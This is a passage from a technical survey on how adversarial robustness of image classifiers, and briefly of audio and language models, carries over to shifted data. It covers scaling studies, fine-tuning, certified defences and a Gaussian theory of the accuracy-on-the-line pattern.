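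A model's accuracy without an attack is an upper limit on its robust accuracy. The most robust network in ARES-Bench, a Swin-L, has 62.3% robust accuracy on the original ImageNet images. Without an attack, it correctly classifies only 18.2% of images in ObjectNet and 11.6% in ImageNet-V. Its robust accuracy must therefore be at least 44 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

Within a family, larger adversarially trained networks do better on both measures. From the smallest to the largest ConvNeXt, robust accuracy rises from 54.3% to 60.1% and the ten-set average from 41.2% to 44.4%. For Swin, the figures rise from 55.6% to 62.3% and from 40.6% to 44.7%. But adversarial training gives a lower ten-set average than ordinary training, and increasing model size does not reliably narrow the gap. The gap is 6.5, 6.4 and 6.6 points for the three sizes of ConvNeXt, though for ResNet it shrinks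 from 3.9 to 2.2 points.

The training recipe can matter as much as model size. Liu and colleagues added two augmentation schemes to a Swin-S: RandAugment, which applies random transformations, and Mixup, which blends two images and their labels. Its robust accuracy rose from 48.7% to 54.9%, nearly as large a gain as they got by moving from Swin-S to Swin-L. When a study changes both the recipe and the size, readers can't tell which one helped.

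### A billion parameters and a billion images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method for adversarial training with larger models and more data. It increased the size of the largest adversarially trained ImageNet networks from about 200 million parameters to 1,013 million, and the training data from about 1.3 million images to about 1.3 billion.

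Most of that data came from the web with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses the text encoder of a CLIP-style model, which turns each caption into a vector and stays fixed during training. The image network learns to produce a vector closer to that of the image's own caption than to those of other captions. The attacker changes the pixels to work against this objective, and training otherwise works like ordinary adversarial training.

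To save computation, Wang and colleagues first trained the network on billions of shrunken images under weak attacks of one or two steps, then on far fewer full-size images under three-step attacks. In a trial with a ViT-B on ImageNet, halving the width and height of the first-stage images cut that stage's computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by two points. Without the second stage, the same network had a robust accuracy of 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

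The next table shows how performance changed with scale. Robust accuracy is measured against a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255, and the count of images seen includes repeats.

| Model | Training data | Images seen in the first stage | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 256 million | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 76.5 | 54.9 |
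| ViT-L | ImageNet and ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet and ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet and ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet and LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Larger models and more data help most when combined. With ImageNet, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H adds only 0.2 points of robust accuracy, but with ImageNet-21K it adds 2.2. Replacing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K adds 1.4 points to ViT-L even when the network sees the same number of images. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly found that model size and data need to be balanced on CIFAR-10. The two web-scale rows are harder to interpret because the data, the length of training and the kind of supervision all change at once.

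The best architecture also depends on scale. With ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt-B beats a ViT-B by 1.7 points, but with LAION-400M, a ViT-L beats a ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points. OODRobustBench compared architectures only at the smaller scale, so its ranking may not carry over to networks trained on web data.

The final model, a ViT-g, reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the previous best, a Swin-L, and used about 12 times as much computation. Clean accuracy rose from 78.9% to 83.9%. The share of correctly classified images that remained correct under attack rose from 76% to 85%, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain in robust accuracy. The rest comes from the higher clean accuracy.

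Wang and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ attacks but also tested against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The ViT-g has 70.4% robust accuracy with an ℓ2 limit of 2 and 46.7% with an ℓ1 limit of 75, which caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The best earlier ℓ∞-trained model had 56.2% and 33.8%. These are large gains under threat shift, but in OODRobustBench such gains rarely carried over to shifted images.

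Training on synthetic images may also produce such scores. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report a robust accuracy of 71.54% on ImageNet using synthetic images. They also found that the training loss could start to oscillate, which led to overfitting, and proposed ways to limit this. Their score is slightly higher than AdvXL's, but the two are comparable only if both teams used the same attack limit.

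Scores on the small-image datasets have moved much less. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader was still Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model. On CIFAR-100, which has same-sized images in 100 classes, the top RobustBench entry that month was a Wide ResNet from 2023 with 42.66% robust accuracy. The runner-up was the same network with an added operation that simplifies its internal signals. It scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered that to 42.25%.

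### Where the line would put the largest model

The Swin-L that AdvXL surpassed is probably the same network that leads OODRobustBench's ImageNet group. Wang and colleagues credit it to Liu and colleagues. The two entries have the same clean accuracy, and their robust accuracies differ by 0.2 points. On shifted images, this Swin-L has 23.6% robust accuracy, almost exactly what the ImageNet line predicts.

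The same line predicts 29% robust accuracy on shifted images for a model with 71.0% on the original images (0.486 × 71.0 − 5.8). The largest recent gain in robust accuracy on ImageNet would therefore raise robust accuracy on shifted images by about five points. The probit line through ResNet-50 and Swin-L predicts 32%. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues attack only ImageNet images, so their results can't show which prediction is more accurate.

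Attacking the ViT-g on the shifted sets would take far less computation than training it took. A score near 29% would mean the straight line still holds 11 points beyond the models used to fit it. A score of 32% would be ambiguous, because some existing ImageNet models are already nearly three points above the line. A score well above 35% would be hard to explain by ordinary scatter or curvature alone.

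The reasons to expect a score above the line come mostly from clean accuracy. In ARES-Bench, a ConvNeXt-S pretrained on ImageNet-21K has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as a ConvNeXt-L without that pretraining, which is about four times its size (84.6% against 84.3%). The smaller network is 4.1 points ahead on ImageNet-R, 3.5 on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.6 on ObjectNet, but 4.7 points behind on Stylized-ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy on natural shifts also supports this expectation. If an adversarially trained network gained clean accuracy on shifted images in the same way and still resisted attacks equally well, its robust accuracy on those images would rise too.

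In OODRobustBench's comparisons on CIFAR-10, extra training data moved models almost entirely along the line relating robust accuracy on the original data to robust accuracy on shifted data. This is evidence against extra data improving robust accuracy under shift beyond what the line predicts. But the extra data was meant to resemble CIFAR-10, so the result may not hold for web datasets, which also contain drawings, odd viewpoints and bad weather, much like the shifted test sets.

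If DataComp-1B contains many paintings and cartoons, ImageNet-R is not far from the ViT-g's training data, and a high score there would be partly due to the smaller shift. This matters little to someone deploying the model, but the score would be much weaker evidence that robustness carries over to unfamiliar images than the same score from a network trained on ImageNet alone.

### Scale without adversarial training

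Most large vision models have had no adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers 36 of them, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They include CLIP models, self-supervised DINOv2 models and ordinary classifiers. The ETH Zurich study reports an attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after an attack alters them.

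These attacks do not search for the worst permitted change. None of them uses the model's gradients, and the changes have no size limit. The team gave equal weight to six categories: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric pattern, manipulations with objects from the COCO image collection, and two dataset shifts, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. A low success rate is therefore evidence that a model handles altered images well on average, but only weak evidence that its robust accuracy is high.

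A smaller difficulty is that the paintings in ImageNet-R have no unaltered originals. For such sets, the team estimated the success rate by comparing accuracy on the changed images with accuracy on a similar unchanged set. Where they could check these estimates, they were about three points too low on average but ranked the models consistently.

With *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training images, two separate fits give the success rate in per cent:

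$$\text{ASR}=55.5-3.16\log_{10}D \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{ASR}=141.2-13.39\log_{10}N$$

Ten times the data goes with a success rate 3.2 points lower, a much smaller effect than that of ten times the parameters. But larger models usually have larger training sets, with a correlation of 0.59 in this group, so each formula includes some of the other factor's effect. The team therefore also fitted both at once:

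$$\text{ASR}=137.7-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}N$$

The effect of data almost disappears when the formula also includes model size. Between the smallest and the largest training set, the first formula predicts a fall of 13 points, and the joint one a fall of only 2. Together, the two fits imply that models with ten times the data have about 1.6 times as many parameters on average. This difference in size accounts for 2.7 of the 3.16 points that the first formula attributes to each tenfold increase in data.

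Pretraining data does seem to matter. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more data nearly always did better. But the largest datasets are also among the least carefully selected, so comparing them by number of images mixes the effects of quantity and quality. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but did not beat it. The 36 models also come from different developers and were trained with different methods, so comparing them can't separate all these effects.

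The results also seem to conflict with AdvXL, where more data helped a great deal but enlarging the network alone hardly helped beyond ViT-L. However, the two studies measure different things, and adversarial training probably needs more data because the network has to classify every permitted version of each image correctly.

ARES-Bench is more informative about worst-case attacks on ordinary models. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised a ViT-L's average accuracy across the ten test sets from 35.4% to 57.4%, but under AutoAttack it made ViT more robust and Swin less robust. Among self-supervised methods, robust accuracy rose with MoCo v3, which trains a network to recognise different views of the same image, and fell with MAE, which trains it to fill in hidden patches. Some of the ordinary networks with the highest clean accuracy, including a Swin-B, lost accuracy fastest as the attack limit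 grew. All of them remained less robust than adversarially trained networks. Large-scale ordinary training therefore improves accuracy on shifted images far more reliably than it improves resistance to attacks.

The ETH Zurich team also compared models with people. Six volunteers sorted pictures from ten easy ImageNet classes, some covered by a geometric pattern of varying strength, and averaged above 93% accuracy at every strength. The best models misclassified about 13% of the most heavily covered pictures. People could still recognize the original classes in these pictures, unlike in some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues studied, so the errors are failures of the models.

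Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 for three epochs with such patterns on half of the images enabled it to handle new shapes, sizes and rotations of the pattern, but not new colours.

### Adversarial training that starts from a pretrained model

Training a billion-parameter network adversarially from scratch takes a lot of compute, so it would be convenient to make a large ordinary model robust afterwards. Liu and colleagues tried several starting points for adversarial training on ImageNet.

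| Network | Starting point | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random weights | 76.6 | 57.3 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K | 77.5 | 57.4 |
| Swin-B | SimMIM (fills in hidden patches) | 77.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B | Random weights | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B | CLIP's image network | 69.0 | 42.8 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made training faster but the final network no more robust. Starting from CLIP weights gave robust accuracy seven points lower than starting from random weights. With only 1,000 test images, the small differences for Swin-B could be due to chance, but CLIP's seven-point deficit is too large for that. Liu and colleagues' training curves suggest that adversarial training largely overwrote what CLIP had learned. They think this happened because CLIP's image network had learned to match images with text, and its features had to be reorganised once it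 was separated from the text network.

AdvXL kept CLIP's text encoder, trained on attacked web images throughout, and reached far higher robust accuracy. The comparison is not fair because AdvXL also used much more computation. Still, the result fits the idea that a large dataset improves robustness mainly when the network trains on attacked versions of its images. Singh and colleagues gained 4.5 points by starting from an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so pretraining can help in some cases, and the CLIP result may not hold for other training recipes.

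In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) studied how adversarial robustness changes when a pretrained model adapts to a new task without adversarial training. They fine-tuned a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K in seven ways and tested 231 models in all. The seven ways were updating all the weights, updating only the final layer, and five methods that train a small number of parameters, including LoRA and BitFit, which changes only the bias terms in each layer.

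Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attacked the models repeatedly during fine-tuning, using PGD with a small perturbation limit of 1/255. On Caltech256, an image dataset with 256 object classes, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps under most methods, but robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. They believe that the network first adapts the general features it already has, and later learns fine details of the new data that are predictive but easy for an attacker to change.

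Accuracy on shifted images showed a different pattern. The researchers measured it on DomainNet, which shows the same classes in six styles, such as clip art, quick drawings and photographs. They tuned each model on one style and tested it on the others without an attack. Accuracy on the other styles followed accuracy on the training style, rising at first and then levelling off, with only a slight decline at the end.

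The study suggests that a model can keep its accuracy on shifted images during a stage of training in which its resistance to attacks falls by more than half. It doesn't show both changes in the same model, because the two curves come from different datasets and the DomainNet images were not attacked. If both changes do occur in one model, its robust accuracy on shifted images would probably peak early too, because its clean accuracy on those images stays level while its resistance to attacks declines.

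Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why the number of trained parameters matters. In their model, a linear classifier adds up *d* weak features, each with a mean of η in the direction of the true class and random noise of variance 1. Fine-tuning increases the weight on *k* of these features. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires

$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

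The theory doesn't explain why the methods differ. It implies that updating everything (*k* = *d*) lets the classifier succeed with weaker and more fragile features, but the calculation counts the *k* reweighted features twice, as if they were new, independent evidence. If fine-tuning doubles every weight, the classifier's decisions don't change, so the requirement should remain 2.33/√*d*.

The measured differences don't depend on this theory. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues scored each fine-tuning method by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. BitFit beat full fine-tuning on all five datasets, including by 0.21 to 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.33 to 0.26 on Caltech256. LoRA beat full fine-tuning on four datasets and lost to it on Caltech256. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy on unseen styles, 73%, compared with 61%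 for training only the final layer. The other methods came close to full fine-tuning.

Those results concern ordinary fine-tuning, but they resemble the SAFT experiment with adversarial fine-tuning, where training few weights also preserved more robustness. SAFT's ViT-B was pretrained on ImageNet, which is much smaller than the datasets used to train CLIP or AdvXL, so the experiment doesn't show whether pretraining on web-scale data would increase or eliminate that advantage.

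## Evidence from other settings: several training domains, certified defences, sound and text

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from attacks on image classifiers trained on a single source of images. A few studies cover models trained on several kinds of image at once, robustness established by proofs instead of attacks, or models for sound or text. They include far fewer models than the 706 in OODRobustBench, but they give some idea of whether its pattern holds beyond CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

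### Training on several domains

A classifier that has learned from photographs, paintings and cartoons might cope better with sketches than one that has seen only photographs. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested how well such classifiers resist attacks in a new domain. They trained a ResNet-50 on several domains, then attacked it on one that they had left out of the training. They used five datasets:

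- PACS: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches
- OfficeHome: everyday objects in four styles
- VLCS: photographs from four older collections
- TerraIncognita: wild animals photographed by automatic cameras in different places
- Camelyon17: the tissue slides described earlier, with four hospitals for training and another for testing

All the networks started from ImageNet weights. Some were then adversarially trained with PGD, with equal weight on clean and attacked images, and others were trained with TRADES. The attack limit was 2/255, half the usual limit for ImageNet. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack and averaged over several training runs. The last column is calculated from them.

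| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy, training domains → new domain (%) | Robust accuracy, training domains → new domain (%) | Share of robust accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | PGD | 92.8 → 75.3 | 76.0 → 56.7 | 75% |
| PACS | TRADES | 91.2 → 72.3 | 79.9 → 58.0 | 73% |
| OfficeHome | PGD | 72.0 → 52.2 | 52.3 → 34.0 | 65% |
| OfficeHome | TRADES | 69.1 → 48.5 | 54.5 → 35.8 | 66% |
| VLCS | PGD | 79.7 → 69.2 | 58.8 → 47.1 | 80% |
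| VLCS | TRADES | 78.6 → 69.4 | 63.0 → 52.8 | 84% |
| TerraIncognita | PGD | 71.6 → 27.5 | 52.9 → 4.0 | 7% |
| TerraIncognita | TRADES | 69.8 → 25.3 | 58.6 → 5.5 | 9% |
| Camelyon17 | PGD | 95.3 → 91.4 | 83.3 → 61.0 | 73% |
| Camelyon17 | TRADES | 93.6 → 90.5 | 85.9 → 67.6 | 79% |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains. Their results fit this conclusion on four of the five datasets, but on TerraIncognita the models lost more than 90% of their robust accuracy.

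Much of the drop in robust accuracy on TerraIncognita comes from lower clean accuracy. The PGD-trained model correctly classifies only 28% of the pictures from a new place even without an attack. Its correct answers are also much less likely to survive the attack there, at 14% compared with 74% in familiar places.

Camelyon17 shows a different failure. At the new hospital, the PGD-trained model still classifies 91% of the slides correctly, only four points fewer than at the familiar hospitals. Its robust accuracy falls by 22 points, which a hospital that checked only clean accuracy would miss. About 19 of those points come from weaker resistance to attack.

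Alhamoud and colleagues did not directly test whether clean accuracy on a new domain predicts robust accuracy there, but their results suggest that it does when comparing datasets and that it is a poor guide to which training method is more robust. For a given training method, the five datasets rank in the same order by clean accuracy as by robust accuracy, partly because some tasks are harder than others (Camelyon17 has two classes and OfficeHome has 65). Ordinary training has the highest clean accuracy on every new domain but almost no robust accuracy. TRADES has higher robust accuracy than PGD training on all five new domains but lower clean accuracy on four of them.

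Robust accuracy on the training domains is a better guide, since TRADES also beats PGD training there on all five datasets. The size of its lead is less predictable. On PACS, it shrinks from 3.9 points on the training domains to 1.3 on the new one, while on VLCS it grows from 4.3 to 5.7. With only two methods per dataset, the study can't show whether robust accuracy on the training domains and on the new domain are linearly related.

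Small differences in the table may also be noise. On the new PACS domain, the PGD-trained model scores 56.7% under AutoAttack and 55.8% under PGD. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so it should have given the lower score if both attacks had used the same models and images.

### Certificates on corrupted images

A certificate is a proof that no change to an image within a stated distance, the certified radius, alters the classifier's prediction. The proof holds for every attack within that radius, including attacks nobody has tried.

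Randomised smoothing produces certificates for large networks. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes it, the method adds random Gaussian noise to copies of an image, classifies each copy and predicts the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the attack, so the attack can change only a few of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading class wins a share *p*_A of the votes and the runner-up a share *p*_B, then the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is

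$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function from the first section. In practice, researchers estimate *p*_A from many noisy copies and assume that all the other votes go to the runner-up, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). With σ = 0.5, a 99% share of the votes gives a radius of 1.16, a 90% share gives 0.64 and a 60% share only 0.13.

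Corruption shrinks the radius because the model gives the same answer on fewer of the noisy copies of a foggy picture. The certificate is still valid, but it covers only smaller attacks. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the model classifies correctly and with a large enough radius. The 2019 paper reports 49% certified accuracy on unshifted ImageNet images at a radius of about 0.5.

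The 2022 conference paper *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, by Sun, Mehra and colleagues, examines how certificates change on corrupted images. Their 2021 preprint, *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, reports that smoothed models are especially vulnerable to low-frequency corruptions, such as fog and other weather effects, which change the broad areas of light and colour in an image more than its fine detail.

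The training noise probably explains part of this weakness. Photographs vary mostly in their broad areas, so random noise drowns out the fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images has to rely on the broad areas, which fog changes. To address this, Sun and colleagues propose FourierMix, which alters the training images across a wider range of frequencies.

OODRobustBench shows a similar pattern in adversarially trained models, whose robust accuracy falls far more under fog and low contrast than under Gaussian noise. These models show the pattern without training on random noise, so smoothing is not the only possible cause.

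Alhamoud and colleagues also certified models on new domains. On PACS, the average certified radius of a ResNet-50 was only about 6% smaller on the unseen domain. Certified accuracy dropped about four times as much at the new hospital in Camelyon17 as it did on PACS. They describe the average radius as covering correctly classified images. If it leaves out misclassified ones, it understates the loss, because a model can misclassify many more images without lowering the average.

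Alhamoud and colleagues then tested whether certificates carry over better to domains that look more like the training images. They measured how much the domains differ using FID, the statistical distance used earlier to judge synthetic images. Photographs were the furthest from the other three PACS domains, with an FID of 34.3, yet when photographs were the new domain, the certified radius against shifts in position was slightly larger than on the training domains. They conclude that visual similarity does not predict how well robustness carries over.

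ImageNet pretraining is another possible explanation. If these networks started from ImageNet weights, as those in the attack experiments did, they had already been trained on more than a million photographs. FID measured only how far the photographs in PACS were from its paintings, cartoons and sketches, so it would not reflect that earlier training. Four domains are also too few to rule out a relationship.

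*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) presents a later method, GLEAN, which aims to make certified robustness generalise across domains. GLEAN uses causal reasoning to try to separate features that determine the label from features that only tend to occur with it. The paper reports that GLEAN worked on synthetic and real datasets.

### Certified training and corrupted digits

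Other certificates need no random noise. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a range of inputs through the network and computes bounds on the output. For example, suppose a small network computes 2 − max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the maximum lies between 0 and 2, and so does the output. This proves that the output is never negative for these inputs. Certified training adjusts the network to make such bounds tight enough to prove that its predictions stay the same across the input range.

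Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, compared six certified training methods, all based on IBP, with two kinds of adversarial training. They also tested the networks on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 types of corruption, and divided each network's accuracy on the corrupted digits by its accuracy on the originals. They neither attacked nor certified the corrupted digits, so the result covers only accuracy without an attack and can't show whether certified robustness carries over to corrupted digits.

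Certified training improved this ratio over ordinary training on most corruptions, but both it and adversarial training failed on changed brightness. Certified training did better than adversarial training on digits reduced to their outlines, but worse on digits with an added stripe.

Mao and colleagues found no strong correlation between a method's rank in certified accuracy and its rank on the corrupted digits. The MNIST result is weak evidence because all six methods have certified accuracies between 93.6% and 94.0% at the larger of the two attack limits, so tiny differences determine their ranking. The CIFAR-10 networks differ more, with certified accuracies from 56.0% to 64.4% at a limit of 2/255, and Mao and colleagues report consistent results for them on CIFAR-10-C.

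### Bird sounds

Monitoring birds by sound involves a large shift between training and use. The training recordings usually feature one bird at close range, while microphones left in the field pick up wind, other noise and several species at once. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained two networks, a ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, on close-range recordings and tested them on seven sets of field recordings. AudioProtoPNet also uses a ConvNeXt backbone, but classifies a sound by comparing it with learned examples of each species.

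The networks receive each recording as a spectrogram, an image of how loud each pitch is over time, so the attacker can change it like any other image. Heinrich and colleagues used a version of TRADES with a one-step attack and small adversarial changes to the network's weights. They scored the networks by average precision, averaged over species. This score is high when a network ranks recordings with a given species above those without it, and its maximum is 1.

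Adversarial training raised the average score on unattacked field recordings from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, was on noisy recordings with many overlapping calls. Training against attacks on the network's internal representation of the sound helped less than training against attacks on its predictions, and it lowered ConvNeXt's score by 0.03 on one of the seven sets.

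These gains contrast with the results of Alhamoud and colleagues, where adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on every new domain. They are closer to the ARES-Bench results, where adversarial training raised accuracy on drawings but lowered it on odd viewpoints. Adversarial training may help when the shift resembles the changes an attack makes, and background noise may be such a shift.

The attack may not explain all of the improvement, because the ordinary networks also trained without the changes to the weights, which can improve a network on their own. Heinrich and colleagues chose the attack limit using another set of field recordings, so the method was tuned with some information about the kind of shift. They also found that adversarial training tended to help more where the shift was larger. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the main method and 0.75 for the variant, both below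 the value of about 0.79 needed for significance at the 5% level with seven test sets.

Resistance to attack improved much less convincingly, so adversarial training worked better here as data augmentation than as a defence. Heinrich and colleagues scored how much of its performance a network keeps under attack, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). With attacks limited to 0.01, adversarial training raised this score from 0.02 to 0.10 for ConvNeXt and from 0.03 to 0.15 for AudioProtoPNet. With a limit of 0.05, both networks scored practically zero, although they had trained against attacks up to 0.1. The one-step attack used in training was probably too weak to prepare them for the ten-step attack in the test.

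### Language models

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested three language models from 2023: LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA2 with 13 billion, and Mixtral, which has about 45 billion but uses only some of them for each word. They used two benchmarks of text altered with misspellings or swapped synonyms, and two of text they assumed was unfamiliar to the models: product reviews from the online shop Flipkart and medical cases from DDXPlus.

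They compared each model's normal performance with its performance under two prompting strategies, without retraining the models. With Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) prompting, the model finds and corrects suspicious text before answering. With in-context rewriting (ICR), it rewrites the input to resemble a set of examples. On the unfamiliar text, they also tried AHP with adapted prompts.

For each model, Yang and colleagues rescaled the accuracies on every benchmark so that the worst strategy scored 0 and the best 1, then fitted a line relating scores on altered text to scores on unfamiliar text. The slope was about zero for LLaMA2-7B, negative for LLaMA2-13B and positive for Mixtral. They warn that the result is not definite, and that one benchmark strongly influenced the negative slope. AHP lowered LLaMA2-13B's accuracy on one set of altered text from 77.4% to 58.3%, but raised it on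 Flipkart from 75.7% to 80.5%.

A line fitted to results from three or four strategies can easily slope either way by chance. With three independent points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to pass the usual 5% test. Pairing the same strategies across several benchmarks adds points, but they are not independent.

The rescaling makes this worse because it stretches even tiny differences to the full range from 0 to 1. LLaMA2-7B shows the effect. Using only normal performance, AHP and ICR, which all four benchmarks share, the published accuracies give a slope of about −0.7 with Flipkart and +0.7 with DDXPlus. The two cancel out, which produces the "neutral" result. The DDXPlus accuracies behind the positive slope are probably 14.0%, 13.5% and 16.0%, a range of two or three cases out of 100. (The paper prints the last as 60.0%, apparently by mistake, since the matching recall is 16.0%, but the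 slope is about the same with either figure.)

Three models are also too few to establish an effect of model size. Mixtral is the largest, but it also has a different design and comes from a different company. A convincing test would need dozens of models, unrescaled accuracies, and text that is both unfamiliar and attacked.

### Comparison with the image benchmark

Alhamoud and colleagues come closest to repeating OODRobustBench, because they attacked the same models on familiar and new images. In both studies, robust accuracy falls under shift, and models that are more robust on familiar images are usually more robust on new ones. Alhamoud and colleagues' models keep 65% to 84% of their robust accuracy outside TerraIncognita, while the adversarially trained models in the leaderboard table above keep 59% to 72% on CIFAR-10 and 29% to 42% on ImageNet. Training on several domains could explain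 the difference, but so could the smaller attack limit or the choice of datasets. Repeating the experiment with a single training domain and the same attack limit would show how much the extra domains help.

The work on randomised smoothing and the benchmark both find that fog harms robustness, although certified radius and robust accuracy have different units. The studies of digits, bird sounds and language models do not compare robust accuracy on original and shifted data. Mao and colleagues did not attack the corrupted digits, and Yang and colleagues tested altered text and unfamiliar text separately. Heinrich and colleagues attacked shifted data but report no scores for attacks on close-range recordings. Attacking their networks on close-range recordings held back from training would supply the missing score.

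## Theory: why there is a line and when it should break

Models with very different designs and training fall close to one line, and the experiments alone do not explain why. A few mathematical models partly explain it. They replace photographs with points from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and neural networks with linear classifiers, so every accuracy can be calculated from a formula.

### Two Gaussian clouds

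Miller and colleagues start from a task with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, and the inputs of each class form a round cloud. The clouds have their centres at **μ** and −**μ** and the same standard deviation σ in every direction:

$$x\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mu,\;\sigma^2 I)$$

A dataset shift moves the centres and changes the spread:

$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma$$

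The factor α scales the distance between the clouds, and γ scales their spread. The term βΔ is a displacement of length β in a random direction Δ.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in *x* by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the sum. With θ for the list of weights, its accuracy on the original data is Φ(*z*), where

$$z=\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

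This *z* is the distance from a cloud's centre to the classifier's decision boundary, measured in standard deviations. It is also the probit of the accuracy. On the shifted data, the probit is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,z+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line on probit axes with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term is the deviation from the line. It is small when *d* is large, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *p*, the deviation is no larger than

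$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/p)}{d}}$$

The proof's only assumption about training is that the classifier's weights do not depend on Δ. Any method that learns from the original data alone satisfies it.

Miller and colleagues simulated this with *d* = 100,000, σ ≈ 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. A classifier with 84.1% accuracy on the original data has a probit of 1, which corresponds on the line to a probit of 0.7, or 75.8% accuracy, on the shifted data. The sideways move typically changes the shifted accuracy by only about 1.6 percentage points. Nearest-neighbour and random-forest classifiers followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof does not cover them.

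Other assumptions can produce a line. Miller and colleagues describe an earlier model by Recht and colleagues in which every image has a hardness and every classifier has a skill. If hardness follows a Gaussian distribution and the shift changes that distribution, accuracies again fall on a probit line. But nobody knows what hardness corresponds to in a real image, whereas the model with two clouds at least shows which changes to the data should break the line.

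### Changes that break the line for clean accuracy

Adding equal noise to every coordinate breaks the line if the original clouds are not round. Suppose each cloud has a covariance matrix Σ, which describes its spread in every direction, and the shift adds noise of variance *s*². The classifier's variance then grows by the factor

$$1+\frac{s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}$$

This factor depends on the weights θ unless the variance given by Σ is the same in all directions. Classifiers that rely on directions in which the original data varies little lose the most accuracy.

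In Miller and colleagues' simulation of this case, 490 of the 500 coordinates have a variance of 1/2 and the other ten have a variance of 1/200. The shift adds 1/8 to every variance. For a typical **μ** in this set-up, a classifier that uses only the ten low-variance coordinates, with ideal weights, has 97.7% accuracy on the original data and 65.3% on the shifted data. One that uses only the other 490 starts lower, at 91.9%, but drops only to 89.5%. If the added noise has the same shape as the clouds, every classifier's *z* shrinks by the same factor and the accuracies fall on a line again. This is consistent with the higher R² that Miller and colleagues found when they matched the noise to CIFAR-10's covariance.

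A shift aimed at one classifier also breaks the line. Miller and colleagues pointed Δ directly opposite the weights of one simulated classifier and scaled it to 3% of its usual length. By the formula above, this lowers the classifier's probit by 0.47, about ten times the effect of a typical random Δ at full length. A classifier expected to score 75.8% would score 59%.

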